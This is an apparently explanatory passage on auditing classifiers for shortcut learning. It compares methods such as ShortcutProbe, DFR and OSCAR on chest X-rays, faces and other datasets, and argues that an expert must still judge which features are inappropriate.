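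| Task | Worst subgroup, before | Worst subgroup, after | Overall, before | Overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 80.3% | 90.8% | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Blond hair | 45.6% | 83.4% | 95.2% | 91.4% |
| Chest X-rays | 22.0% | 75.0% | 90.8% | 79.0% |
| Sentence pairs | 67.0% | 74.3% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Toxic comments | 58.5% | 79.9% | 92.2% | 88.5% |

These are large gains in the worst subgroup, although overall accuracy on chest X-rays fell by almost 12 percentage points. The gains don't show that the method correctly identified the shortcuts, because the classifier also did better than with no such correction when Zheng and colleagues used random directions instead. On chest X-rays, a version of DFR that used only class labels also reached 72.7% in the worst subgroup.

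The directions may also contain a core feature. If a classifier diagnoses arthritis in a healthy knee because the joint is slightly narrow, ShortcutProbe could treat narrowing as a shortcut, since arthritic knees share it, even though it is a real sign of arthritis. An auditor would have to identify the feature the directions represent, for example by looking at the images that score highest on them, and then edit that feature.

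### A statistical test for features that people can't see

A patient's sex can't be pasted onto an X-ray, and people may not be able to see which parts of the image reveal it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes OSCAR, a test for such cases. Like Achara and colleagues' 2026 method, OSCAR compares the classifier with a balanced reference classifier and a model that predicts the attribute.

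For each model, OSCAR takes each region's median attribution rank over all the test images and calculates the same partial correlation from these medians. To see whether chance could explain the result, it shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often shuffling gives a correlation at least as strong.

Achara and colleagues tested this on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, using training data in which sex or gender was closely linked to the label. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. When they added more exceptions to this link, the correlation fell towards zero for chest X-rays and below zero for faces, while accuracy in the worst subgroup rose. This pattern is much stronger evidence than a single high correlation would be.

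A probe was far less informative. It recovered a patient's sex almost equally well from the representations of one strongly biased X-ray classifier (AUC 0.924) and its balanced counterpart (AUC 0.909), although the balanced classifier was much more accurate in its worst subgroup.

OSCAR has several weaknesses. It assumes that the same region shows roughly the same part of the body in every image, and it can miss a shortcut that the attribution maps don't show. The shuffling treats regions as interchangeable, but neighbouring regions tend to have similar scores, so results may look more significant than they are. Two models can also attend to the same region for different reasons.

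Achara and colleagues therefore also used OSCAR's maps of the regions to adjust the networks' internal signals, as in their 2026 method. In one hair-colour classifier, this raised accuracy in the worst subgroup from 20.8% to 74.8%, compared with an average of 21.1% when the regions in the maps were moved at random. For chest X-rays, accuracy in the worst subgroup rose from 25.9% to 30.3% with one network and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% with another. The X-ray shortcut may be spread too widely across the image for this adjustment to work well.

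### Somebody has to judge the feature

None of these tests can establish that a feature is inappropriate. The engineer in the audit had to decide that a tag should not influence a diagnosis, and CFKD needs a teacher who knows the core feature. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that every method in their comparison needs an expert at some point.

Even when a feature is easy to see, it can be difficult to judge whether the classifier should rely on it. One dataset contains 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, which the classifier must sort into "primordial" and "growing". Of these, 776 are small and primordial and 459 are large and growing, so a rule that used only size would be right 82% of the time. Biologists distinguish the stages by the layers of cells around the egg, which makes size a shortcut. But a developer might reasonably consider size a good feature, because growing follicles are larger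 on average.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses an AI agent for part of this judgement. The classifier must detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays without relying on chest drains. One version of the agent decides whether a feature of the classifier marks a tube, drain, catheter or line. Another decides whether the feature marks something that is not itself evidence of a collapsed lung. The second version doesn't need to be told which shortcut to look for, but the researchers still had to choose its criterion.
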